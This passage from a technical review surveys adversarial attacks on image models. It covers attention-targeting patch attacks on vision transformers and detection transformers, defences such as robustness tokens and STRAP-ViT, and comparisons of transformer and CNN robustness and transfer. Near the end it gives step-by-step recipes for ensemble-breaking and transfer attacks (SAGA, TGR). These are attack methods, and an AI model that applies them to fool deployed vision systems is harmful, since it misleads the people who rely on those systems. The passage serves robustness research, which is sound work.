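*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar attack at about the same time. It also chooses where to place the adversarial patch, by adding up the attention each token receives from all queries and heads in the fifth layer and picking the image patch with the highest total. The loss then rewards attention to that token in every layer, but it measures attention after the softmax. If the gradients of the attention term and the cross-entropy conflict, the attack removes the conflicting component.

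Choosing the patch by attention and adding an attention loss each made the attack slightly stronger. On 2,500 ImageNet images, DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was 24.8% when the patch location was random, 22.1% when the attack chose it by attention, and 19.0% when the attack also used the attention loss. Most of the damage therefore came from unrestricted changes to a single image patch. When Fu and colleagues summed the attention loss and the attack's other loss without handling conflicts between their gradients, the attack was far weaker and accuracy was 63.5%.

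Lovisotto and colleagues compared the Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool losses using the same momentum-based PGD and a fixed patch location. Patch-Fool's loss, which is defined after the softmax, was less effective than cross-entropy alone, leaving ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy compared with 3.1%. Attention-Fool's loss reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Fu and colleagues also varied how much the attacker could change the pixels of one image patch, and the ranking of architectures reversed as the limit rose. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. With a limit of 128/255, the figures were 14.5% and 24.6%, and with no limit they were 6.3% and 24.0%. Restricting the number of changed pixels had a similar effect. This fits the account of moving keys, because the embedding is linear in the pixels, so a faint change can shift a key only slightly in the first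 layer.

### Natural corruption and adversarial change

Sensor noise, blur and other accidents can also damage an image patch. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared such damage with deliberate attacks. They trained DeiT and ResNet models of similar size with the same recipe, because they had found that training choices alone can change robustness considerably. To test natural damage, they applied 15 types of corruption at the highest severity to random image patches. They ran the attacks for 10,000 gradient steps.

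Their fooling rate is the share of images a model misclassifies after the change, out of those both models classified correctly before it.

| Change to the image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 96 image patches | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Adversarial change of 1 image patch | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial change of 2 image patches | 95.4% | 59.3% |

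Corrupting half the image at random did much less damage to DeiT than one adversarial patch. Visualisations of the model's attention suggest why. DeiT gave less attention to naturally corrupted patches on the main object, but adversarial patches attracted attention. A useless token may do little harm if the model gives it a low weight, but an attacker can optimise the pixels so that the weight is high.

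Gu and colleagues measured the shift with gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the predicted class. An average image patch accounts for 1/196, or 0.5%, of the total gradient. The adversarial patch accounted for about 2% in DeiT-small and about 0.5% in ResNet50. The difference is in the expected direction, but most of DeiT-small's gradient still lay outside the adversarial patch, and gradients are only an indirect measure of attention.

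The attack also depends on alignment with the grid of image patches. Gu and colleagues computed an adversarial patch for DeiT-tiny and then shifted it sideways. The fooling rate was about 29% after a shift of 16 pixels, which moves the adversarial patch exactly onto the next image patch, but only 2.5% after a shift of one pixel. The 16-pixel shift keeps the token's content and changes only its position vector, whereas the one-pixel shift changes the pixels that go into each embedding. An attacker who knows in advance that the adversarial patch will be off the grid can raise the fooling rate by optimising for that. With random placement, the rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% when aligned.

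Two comparisons suggest that attention causes the weakness. Mixer, a network that also divides images into patches but combines them without attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. These architectures also differ from DeiT in other ways, so the comparisons are not conclusive.

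Gu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. With T = 2, a score advantage of 10 becomes 5, and in the example above the attacked key's weight falls from 99.1% to 43.1%. This made DeiT more robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images. An attacker could still seek a larger score advantage, so the temperature makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *PatchGuard* (2025), on detecting anomalies in images, similarly argues for spreading attention over many tokens. Training can also encourage this.

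Two studies disagree on whether DeiT or ResNet is more robust to faint changes in one image patch. With changes limited to about 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 2.9% of the time. At the same limit, Fu and colleagues found the smaller DeiT more robust than ResNet-18, with accuracies of 57.6% and 45.3%. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained models, whose training recipes differ, and placed the patch where they expected it to do the most damage. Either choice could explain the disagreement.

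### Attacks on detection transformers

Object detectors must draw a box around every object in a picture and name it. DETR, the original detection transformer, runs a convolutional network over the image and treats each location in the network's output as a token. A transformer encoder exchanges information between the locations, and a decoder produces the boxes. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the accuracy of the labels and boxes.

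Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions of DETR with an adversarial patch of 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image. They wanted the model to miss objects elsewhere in the image, so they excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch. They applied the attention loss only to the first encoder layer, where they expected large activations from the convolutional network to make the model fragile.

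On 100 images, the cross-entropy attack reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet101 from 54.4 to 31.8, and adding the attention loss reduced it to 2.1. The attention loss alone did just as well, although it does not use the detector's output. The combined attack was much weaker against DETR with a ResNet50, which kept an mAP of 21.0. Across the four models and three sizes of adversarial patch, the attention loss alone beat the cross-entropy loss in 9 of 12 cases.

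Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few locations, chosen based on the query. No single key is available to all queries, so an attack can't redirect them all to one token. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack by Alam and colleagues that gets around this with two adversarial patches. One patch makes nearby tokens attend to the location of the other, which contains the harmful content.

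Jayasundara and colleagues' own attack changes the whole image instead of adding an adversarial patch. Each pixel value changes by at most 8/255, over ten PGD steps. The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens inside the detected boxes. It then pushes these tokens' attention scores towards a fixed target by minimising the mean squared difference. The researchers tried four targets on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset. DINO-Swin-L in the table is a detector with deformable attention, unrelated to the image model DINOv2.

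| Target for the attention scores | DETR-R50, mAP | DINO-Swin-L, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| None (random noise of the same size) | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| All scores equal | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Order of the scores reversed | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Highest score moved to the least attended location, all others at the minimum | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Scores shuffled at random | 2.58 | 9.22 |

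The strongest earlier attack under the same budget, AFOG, targets the detector's output and reduced mAP to 4.1 and 7.3. When Jayasundara and colleagues used equal scores as the target on eight detectors, their attack beat AFOG on seven, but the mAPs on the largest model were close, at 11.6 against 12.2.

Experiments on DETR-R50 also confirmed that attacking the scores before the softmax is more effective than attacking the weights after it. With equal scores as the target, the first attack reduced the model's mAP to 0.97 and the second to 7.96. Attacking the last encoder layer was as effective as attacking all six together. Perturbations built on DETR-R50 also transferred to DINO-R50, reducing its mAP from 49.2 to 12.2.

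Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, since four quite different targets all worked. The experiments don't fully establish this, because the perturbation must change the convolutional network's features to change the attention scores, and those altered features also reach the decoder. Feeding the corrupted attention weights into an otherwise clean run would separate the two effects. Jayasundara and colleagues leave for future work the question of how corrupted attention spreads to the predictions.

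### Massive activations

Even without an attack, trained Transformers often concentrate attention on a few tokens, called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), vision transformers tend to form them in uninformative background regions, where some tokens have unusually large vectors. In some versions of DINOv2, extra tokens called register tokens become the sinks instead, but attention still concentrates on a few tokens.

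Sinks are linked to massive activations, a few values inside the network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Massive activations in a token's vector can give its key a high score with nearly every query. Attention-Fool deliberately produces a similar effect, so one might expect massive activations to make a model easier to attack.

The evidence so far suggests the opposite. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tracked massive activations and robustness during training. In several kinds of network, including ViTs and language models, massive activations grew at about the same time as accuracy under attack. The attacks on the language models perturbed token embeddings rather than words.

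To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack. In a small ViT, zeroing the top four activations reduced consistency from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 38.8%. In a small GPT model, zeroing the largest activations reduced consistency from 59.4% to 2.0%. But the intervention also lowered clean accuracy, from 71.9% to 59.4% in the ViT and from 63.5% to 26.0% in the GPT, so some of the lost consistency may reflect general damage to the model.

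Their explanation concerns the network's non-linear units. With the common ReLU function, a unit switches on or off at the boundary w·x + b = 0, and a representation x lies at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from that boundary. One very large coordinate in x can make this distance large for every unit at once, provided the units give that coordinate enough weight. Small perturbations then switch fewer units, and the network behaves more like a linear function around the input. The proof leaves out attention and normalisation layers, which is a serious gap for Transformers because normalisation rescales each token's vector and sinks affect attention.

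### Defences that add or transform tokens

If attacks disturb massive activations, a defence might restore them. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, reported such disturbances in three large vision models. Attacks lowered the largest activation in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP and raised it in DeiT-III, although the plotted measurements came from a single image.

One defence appends ten learned vectors to the token sequence and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts these vectors so that the features of both clean and attacked images stay close to the original features of the clean image. It needs only 1,600 images and fewer than 200 steps. Without the vectors, PGD with ε = 8/255 reduced the ImageNet accuracy of eight DINOv2 models to between 0.0% and 0.9%. With them, accuracy under attack was between 30.5% and 69.9%, while clean accuracy fell by an average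 of about half a percentage point. AutoAttack gave similar results.

Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but they computed the perturbations on the model without the extra tokens, which they assume the defender keeps secret. In effect, they tested a transfer attack from the public model to the defended one. They did not report an adaptive attack, which would account for the defence by including the tokens when computing gradients. They acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens to build a stronger attack. The results therefore show the value of keeping the tokens secret, but not how well the model would resist an attacker who obtained them.

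*STRAP-ViT* (2026), by Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, defends against adversarial patches by changing suspicious tokens. It converts each token's embedding into a probability distribution and compares it with the average distribution at the same position in clean images, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It then applies a random combination of transformations to the two to eight most unusual tokens, such as shrinking them or limiting their length. The defence requires no training.

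Chattopadhyay and colleagues aim to transform enough tokens to cover at least half of the adversarial patch. A patch of 40 × 40 pixels requires at least four tokens of 16 × 16 pixels. In their tests on ImageNet, a patch of this size reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%.

Unlike Pulfer and colleagues, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. They required the adversarial patch to look no more unusual than the most unusual token of the clean image, and optimised it to work under all the transformations. They report that it lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, but give no table and few details of the optimisation. Their other results also warrant caution, because one table contains an accuracy of 100.3%, and several rows for attacks with multiple adversarial patches exactly repeat the figures for a different attack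 with a single patch. The adaptive attack also had no loss term for drawing attention before the softmax, so adding Attention-Fool's loss under the same constraints could make it stronger.

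## Vision transformers and convolutional networks compared

Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether vision transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks (CNNs). Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up their tests. They agree more about transfer. Perturbations built on one kind of model often fail on the other, but an attacker can make them much more likely to transfer.

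### The early case for vision transformers

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on 20 publicly available ImageNet models, using 1,000 test images. The table shows robust accuracy for seven of these models at four budgets, converted here to grey levels. The last column shows clean accuracy.

| Model | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.3 | 2.6 | Clean |
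|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% | 76.7% |
| Swin-S | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |

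Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. ConvNeXt is a CNN with many of the design features of Transformers, but not attention.

At the smallest budget, a quarter of a grey level, the plain ViTs had roughly three times the robust accuracy of the ResNets. Saving the image in an ordinary file would erase a change that small, so the ViTs' clearest lead is mainly evidence of how close each model's decision boundary lies to ordinary images. At 2.6 grey levels, every model was at or near zero. Swin-S uses attention throughout but did worse than both ResNets, so attention alone doesn't produce the ViTs' advantage.

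Shao and colleagues proposed that ViTs rely less on high-frequency detail, such as edges and fine lines, than convolutional networks do. To test this, they computed ordinary PGD perturbations, kept only the high or only the low frequencies, and added the result to the image. The budget was again 2.6 grey levels. With only the high frequencies, ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of the images correctly and ResNet50-32x4d only 3.3%. With only the low frequencies, they classified 55.8% and 59.0% correctly. When a ResNet supplied the ViT's input tokens, clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but accuracy under the high-frequency perturbation fell to 7.3%. The suggested reason is that fine patterns that happen to correlate with certain labels help on ordinary images, but a faint perturbation can alter them.

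Because the filtering came after the attack, this test shows which part of a normal PGD perturbation causes each model's errors. It doesn't show how well a ViT would resist a perturbation optimised for low frequencies from the start. The phase attack by Kim and colleagues suggests that ViTs may be vulnerable to such perturbations.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also concluded that ViTs are more robust, but their results were mixed. Under ℓ∞ PGD, ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. They attribute the ViTs' robustness to the attacker having to perturb a wider range of frequencies. They also found that smoothing and JPEG compression, which mostly remove high frequencies, did little to undo attacks on plain ViTs. This fits the account of Shao and colleagues, but Aldahdooh and colleagues also observed that ResNet perturbations concentrate at low frequencies, which does not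 fit it.

Shao and colleagues also compared the models using randomised smoothing, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. A classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the consistency of its labels gives a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the prediction. With a denoising network in front of each classifier, they could certify correct predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for 39.7% of images with ViT-S/16, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% with ResNet-50. The denoiser worked less well for ResNet-50, which classified 47.8% of noisy images correctly after denoising, compared with 64.8% for the ViT. Part of the gap in certified accuracy therefore reflects how well each model classifies denoised images.

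Each model's designers had tuned it separately, so the models differed in size, data and training as well as architecture. Shao and colleagues argued that extra pretraining data did not explain the difference in robustness, since a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept only 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest budget. Size doesn't fully explain it either. DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters and no extra data, kept 48.9% under PGD, while ResNet50-32x4d, with 25 million, kept 28.2%. But these two models also had different training recipes, and the SAM row in the table suggests that training can matter a lot, because two versions of ViT-B/16 with different training histories were 20 points apart.

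### Matching size, accuracy and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these differences in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by training DeiT-S and ResNet-50 themselves, for 100 epochs each. Clean accuracies were 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, so most of the large gap in the earlier study disappeared. With ε = 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

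Neither model was usable at that budget, so Bai and colleagues compared versions that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model trains on images perturbed to fool it as it learns. They limited the perturbations to 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
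| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

DeiT-S at first seemed nine points more robust than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation, the usual choice in CNNs, with GELU, the usual choice in Transformers. GELU is smooth, while ReLU has a kink at zero that earlier work had found to weaken adversarial training. With GELU, ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S almost exactly, so for this pair the activation function explains the difference, not attention.

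However, the two models shared only part of their training recipe. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and strong data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and none of those augmentations. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the augmentations. When DeiT-S was trained with the ResNet's recipe, its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about eight points below the GELU ResNet. A fully shared recipe would therefore have favoured the CNN, and it is hard to call any one recipe neutral because each architecture depends so much on its own.

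Bai and colleagues also pasted four textured adversarial patches over up to 10% of the image, this time attacking models without adversarial training. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that the gap came from CutMix, an augmentation used to train DeiT-S that replaces part of one training image with part of another. ResNet-50 kept 49.1% when trained with CutMix and 52.4% when a second augmentation was added, so the augmentation accounted for the 28-point gap. These patches came from a fixed set of textures, whereas Gu and colleagues used gradient-optimised patches that matched the grid of image patches, and DeiT-small had been the more vulnerable model against those.

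Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to the shortened recipe because DeiT performs well below its best without its usual 300 epochs of training and heavier augmentation and regularisation. They compared ConvNeXt with ViT and Swin, using each model's standard recipe, and found that none was clearly better. They tested unusual images and the reliability of the models' confidence, not crafted perturbations, so their results don't settle the dispute about attacks. The results are relevant, though, to the common explanation that attention makes Transformers use more of the image.

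Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned models on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, for example a 0 to a car and a 1 to a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the label. After training, they tested the models with one half randomized. Every model was still at least 95% accurate when the photograph was random, but accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the digit was random. Both transformers and CNNs had learned to use the simpler digit and ignore the photograph, even though attention gives every token in a transformer access to the whole image.

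Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion to Bai and colleagues in *Robust ART*, which introduced the RobustART benchmark to study architecture and training separately. The benchmark covers 49 standard architectures, each trained for 100 epochs with the same schedule and light augmentation. Transformers and Mixers were trained with AdamW because SGD fails on them. The main score is based on the worst result over several attacks. ViT, DeiT and ViTAE (a Transformer with some convolutional features) scored highest. Mixers, which have no attention, also beat the CNNs, while Swin behaved more like a CNN.

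This alignment left ViT-B/16 without its usual augmentation, and its clean accuracy was only 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. The score doesn't reflect this difference, because it evidently leaves out images that a model got wrong before the attack. One adversarially trained model scores 75.8% with a clean accuracy of 74.7%, which would be impossible if those images counted. ViT-B/16's score of 22.3% at the smallest budget would then correspond to about 15% of all test images. Bai and colleagues matched clean accuracy and let the training recipes differ, while Tang and colleagues did nearly the reverse, so neither approach isolates the effect of architecture.

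### Which choices change the answer

The perturbation budget has the largest effect on the comparison. Tang and colleagues found that DeiT was more robust to PGD than ResNeXt, a ResNet variant, at half a grey level, but less robust at two. ViT-B/16's worst-case score fell from 22.3% to 0.06% over the same range. Mahmood and colleagues saw no advantage for ViTs, but they used a budget of about 16 grey levels on ImageNet, at which strong attacks reduce any normally trained model's accuracy to zero. These findings can all be correct, since a lead at half a grey level can disappear before 16.

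The comparison also depends on the strength of the attack. At a quarter of a grey level, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% for Swin-S and 42.4% for ConvNeXt-S, not far below ViT-B/16's 48.9%. AutoAttack reduced the first two to 7.9% and 15.9%, but ViT-B/16 only to 39.8%, so PGD had understated the plain ViT's lead. Tang et al. and Bhojanapalli et al. both found that one-step FGSM, by contrast, can reverse the order and put ResNets ahead of ViTs.

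The effect of model size on robustness is unclear. Many early comparisons set ViT-B, with about 86 million parameters, against ResNet-50, with 25 million. Pinto and colleagues point out that parameter counts can mislead, because ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 have almost the same number, but ViT-L/16 uses smaller image patches and needs four times the computation. Among the models of Shao and colleagues, the smaller ViT-S/16 was more robust than ViT-B/16. Tang and colleagues found that two CNNs with almost equal size and clean accuracy scored 9.6% and 4.1% in the worst case, so robustness can differ by a factor of two within one family of architectures.

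The studies disagree about whether more pretraining data improves robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it helped against perturbations of one grey level. Shao and colleagues saw no benefit, and Tang and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the worst-case scores of both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

Augmentation can raise or lower robustness, depending on the attack. It gave ResNet-50 most of its resistance to textured patches. Tang and colleagues found that it usually reduced robustness to faint perturbations. When they trained ViT-B/16 with its full recipe, clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but the worst-case score at the smallest budget fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

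### Robustness curves and adversarially trained models

Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide all this, so *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy against the budget for the 55 ImageNet models in its benchmark, ARES-Bench. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. The curve shows the share of images still classified correctly at each budget.

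Among normally trained models, plain ViTs resisted larger perturbations best. Swin and some other Transformers had higher clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell faster as the perturbations grew. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k made ViT more robust and Swin less robust, which may be one reason other studies disagreed about the effect of pretraining.

Adversarial training changed the models' ranking. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack with ε = 4/255 on 1,000 images, after adversarial training at the same ε.

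| Model | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24M | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ViT-S | 21M | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48M | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | 47M | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| ViT-B | 83M | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84M | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 84M | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189M | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 187M | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin did better than ConvNeXt at every size, but by at most 2.2 points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. Plain ViT-B was seven points behind ConvNeXt-B, even though its family had been the most resistant under normal training. So a model's robustness after normal training is a poor guide to how much it will gain from adversarial training.

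In Liu and colleagues' results, adversarial training works much better on Transformers only when the comparison is with older CNNs, though their introduction makes the claim about CNNs in general. ViT-S leads ResNet-50 by 9.6 points, close to the gap that Bai and colleagues closed by changing the activation function. Liu and colleagues later conclude that CNNs can be competitive, and they credit features that ConvNeXt shares with Transformers: dividing the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. This explanation is a conjecture, because they didn't remove the features one at a time. Training details mattered more than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. Augmentation and a few other additions raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%.

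The size of the perturbations used in training can also affect such rankings. Under attacks of 4/255, a ResNet-152 that Liu and colleagues trained at 4/255 kept 46.7% accuracy, while one that another group trained on perturbations of up to 16/255 kept 41.0%. Under attacks of 8/255, the second model was more accurate.

### Transfer between the two families

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested transfer between ViTs and ResNets using eight-step PGD with a perturbation limit of one grey level. Perturbations built on ViTs lowered the accuracy of comparable ResNets by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, while those built on ResNets lowered ViT accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

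Mahmood and colleagues used a much larger perturbation budget on ImageNet, ε = 0.062, or about 16 grey levels. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, tried FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum on the surrogate, and reported the result of the most successful attack. Besides ordinary ResNets, they tested Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each figure below is the share of images that the target misclassified.

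| Surrogate | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: BiT-152x4 | Target: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 26.9% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Transfer was high between two ViTs and between two ordinary ResNets, and mostly lower across families. The two BiT models were an exception, with a rate of only 24.9% between them. A cross-family rate of 40.8% still does considerable harm. Losses were tiny at one grey level, so transfer depends strongly on the perturbation budget.

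In both studies, perturbations usually transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. Aldahdooh and colleagues reported the same pattern, as did Shao and colleagues, who used FGSM. Shao and colleagues connect it to their frequency account, in which perturbations built on ViTs rely less on fine patterns. If those patterns are specific to each model, perturbations that rely on them will fail on other models. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for example by filtering the perturbations before transferring them.

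Models that combine features of both families can make good surrogates. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt models produced the most transferable perturbations. Tang and colleagues found that perturbations built on Swin and ViTAE transferred well to every family.

### Combining a vision transformer and a CNN

If most perturbations fool only one family of models, a defender could use both. Mahmood and colleagues paired a ViT-L/16 that takes 512 × 512-pixel images with BiT-152x4, and had the system choose between them at random for each input. They also considered a majority vote and a rule that rejects any image on which the models disagree, but that rule would have rejected many ordinary images.

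This ensemble looks fairly strong in a simple calculation. An attack on the ViT alone always fools the ViT and transfers to BiT-152x4 in 26.3% of cases. If the ensemble picks one of the two models at random, the attack's average success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63%. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 37%, compared with 0% for the ViT alone.

The calculation assumes that the attacker works on only one model. To show that this is a mistake, Mahmood and colleagues built the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which blends the gradients of both. For one CNN and one ViT, each step is

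x′ ← x′ + α · sign(a · ∇L_CNN + b · φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT)

Here α is the step size, a and b are weights that the attacker chooses, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The map φ estimates how much attention each part of the image receives. To compute it, the attack averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, adds an identity matrix for the connection that bypasses attention, multiplies the resulting matrices together across all layers, and multiplies the product by the image.

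With ε = 0.062, SAGA succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images. With ε = 0.031, it succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 84.4% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When one of the two models is selected at random, an example that fools only one of them succeeds half the time. The 91.8% success rate therefore implies that at least about 84% of the ImageNet examples fooled both models. Many adversarial examples work on both families, but an attack on either model alone usually fails to find them.

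SAGA also beat a plain sum of the two gradients, but the sum omitted both the weights a and b and the attention map, so it is unclear which of them helped. The weights alone may explain the improvement, since without them the larger gradient would determine most of the signs.

The ensemble did much better against attackers without access to the weights. Against RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels and was allowed 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. In a second test on CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled all the training data by querying the ensemble, then trained a surrogate ViT-B/32 on these labels. The ensemble kept 57% of its correct answers, 26.2 points more than a single model.

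Besides low transfer, the random choice of model may also contribute to these gains, because RayS relies on consistent outputs and random choice makes them inconsistent. An attacker could submit each image several times to learn how both models respond. In the second test, the attacker could train two surrogates, one from each family, and blend their gradients as SAGA does.

### Attacks designed to transfer

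Ordinary white-box attacks fit the perturbation closely to the surrogate, including its peculiarities. Methods designed for transfer are meant to prevent this, and the older ones were developed for CNNs. Some average the gradient over resized or shifted copies of the image, and others add momentum so that no single gradient dominates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* that methods that transform the image help less when the surrogate is a ViT.

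Pay No Attention, an attack method designed for ViTs, ignores the gradient through the attention weights during backpropagation and keeps only the path through the values. Attention-Fool does the opposite and strengthens the effect on the attention weights. A white-box attacker gains from exploiting exactly how the target distributes its attention, but another model may distribute it differently.

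PatchOut computes the gradient at each step from a random selection of image patches. Because the selection keeps changing, the perturbation can't depend on one precise combination of changes across the whole image. This gives it a better chance of working on a model that combines the patches differently.

A third method, the Self-Ensemble, gets several classifiers out of one ViT by applying the same classification head to the classification token after every layer. It then attacks all their predictions. Zhang and colleagues note that the method doesn't suit ViT variants that have no classification token or add it only in the last few layers.

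Their own method, Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), deals with extreme gradients inside the surrogate. They argue that a few tokens with very large positive or negative gradients tend to reflect features specific to that model. At each attack step, TGR does the following:

1. Backpropagate the loss through the surrogate. In each layer, multiply the gradients by a scaling factor at three places: the attention weights, the queries, keys and values, and the feed-forward network.
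2. For the queries, keys, values and feed-forward network, rank the tokens by their gradient in each channel, and set the k highest and k lowest to zero.
3. For the attention weights, find the most extreme entries in each head, and set the gradients in their whole rows and columns to zero.
4. Continue back to the pixels, and move each pixel value in the direction of the resulting gradient's sign.

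The scaling in step 1 matters because part of the gradient bypasses each component and keeps its full size. A smaller factor gives that part more influence. Scaling the complete gradient would have no effect, since the last step uses only the sign.

Zhang and colleagues tested TGR on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ViT-B/16 and three other Transformers as surrogates. The targets included eight Transformers, four ordinary CNNs and several defended CNNs. TGR's average success rate was 8.8% higher than the best earlier method's on Transformers and 6.2% higher on CNNs. Users can also combine TGR with methods that transform the image, and adapt it to CNN surrogates.

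Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training also made models much harder to fool with transferred perturbations, and that models with higher white-box robustness generally resisted these perturbations better.

A low transfer rate for a normally trained model is much weaker evidence of safety, because it describes one surrogate, one method and one budget, and an attacker may choose a more effective combination. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, attacks with the same budget fooled ViT-B/16 on 9.8% of images when the surrogate was BiT-50x1 and on 90.9% when it was ViT-L/16.

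## Finding word and character changes by search

An attacker can use the gradient to nudge a word's embedding in the most damaging direction, but must then turn the result back into a word. Choosing the vocabulary entry with the nearest embedding usually gives back the original word.

### Why a pixel-style step fails on text

Let D be the distance from a word's embedding to the closest other word. A nudge shorter than D/2 can't change the word, because the original word is still the nearest. A longer nudge, of length r at an angle θ to the line between the two words, ends up nearer the other word only if r · cos θ exceeds D/2. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.036, so r would have to be about 14 times D. In a vocabulary of 30,000, some word will probably line up better by chance, but even a cosine of 0.15 requires a nudge more than three times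 as long as D, and the word it reaches may not have a similar meaning.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach on three older kinds of text classifier and two sets of film reviews. It applied FGSM to the word vectors and replaced each result with the nearest real word. The attack succeeded on 25% to 41% of reviews and changed only 4% to 11% of the words, which suggests that the nearest word to most of the perturbed vectors was the original one. The paper's own search-based attack changed a similar share of words and succeeded on 80% to 95% of reviews. None of the classifiers was a Transformer, but BERT's embedding table poses the same problem.

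Gradients can still help an attacker choose among real words, but many of the best-known text attacks search through possible changes using only the model's outputs.

### Four parts of a text attack

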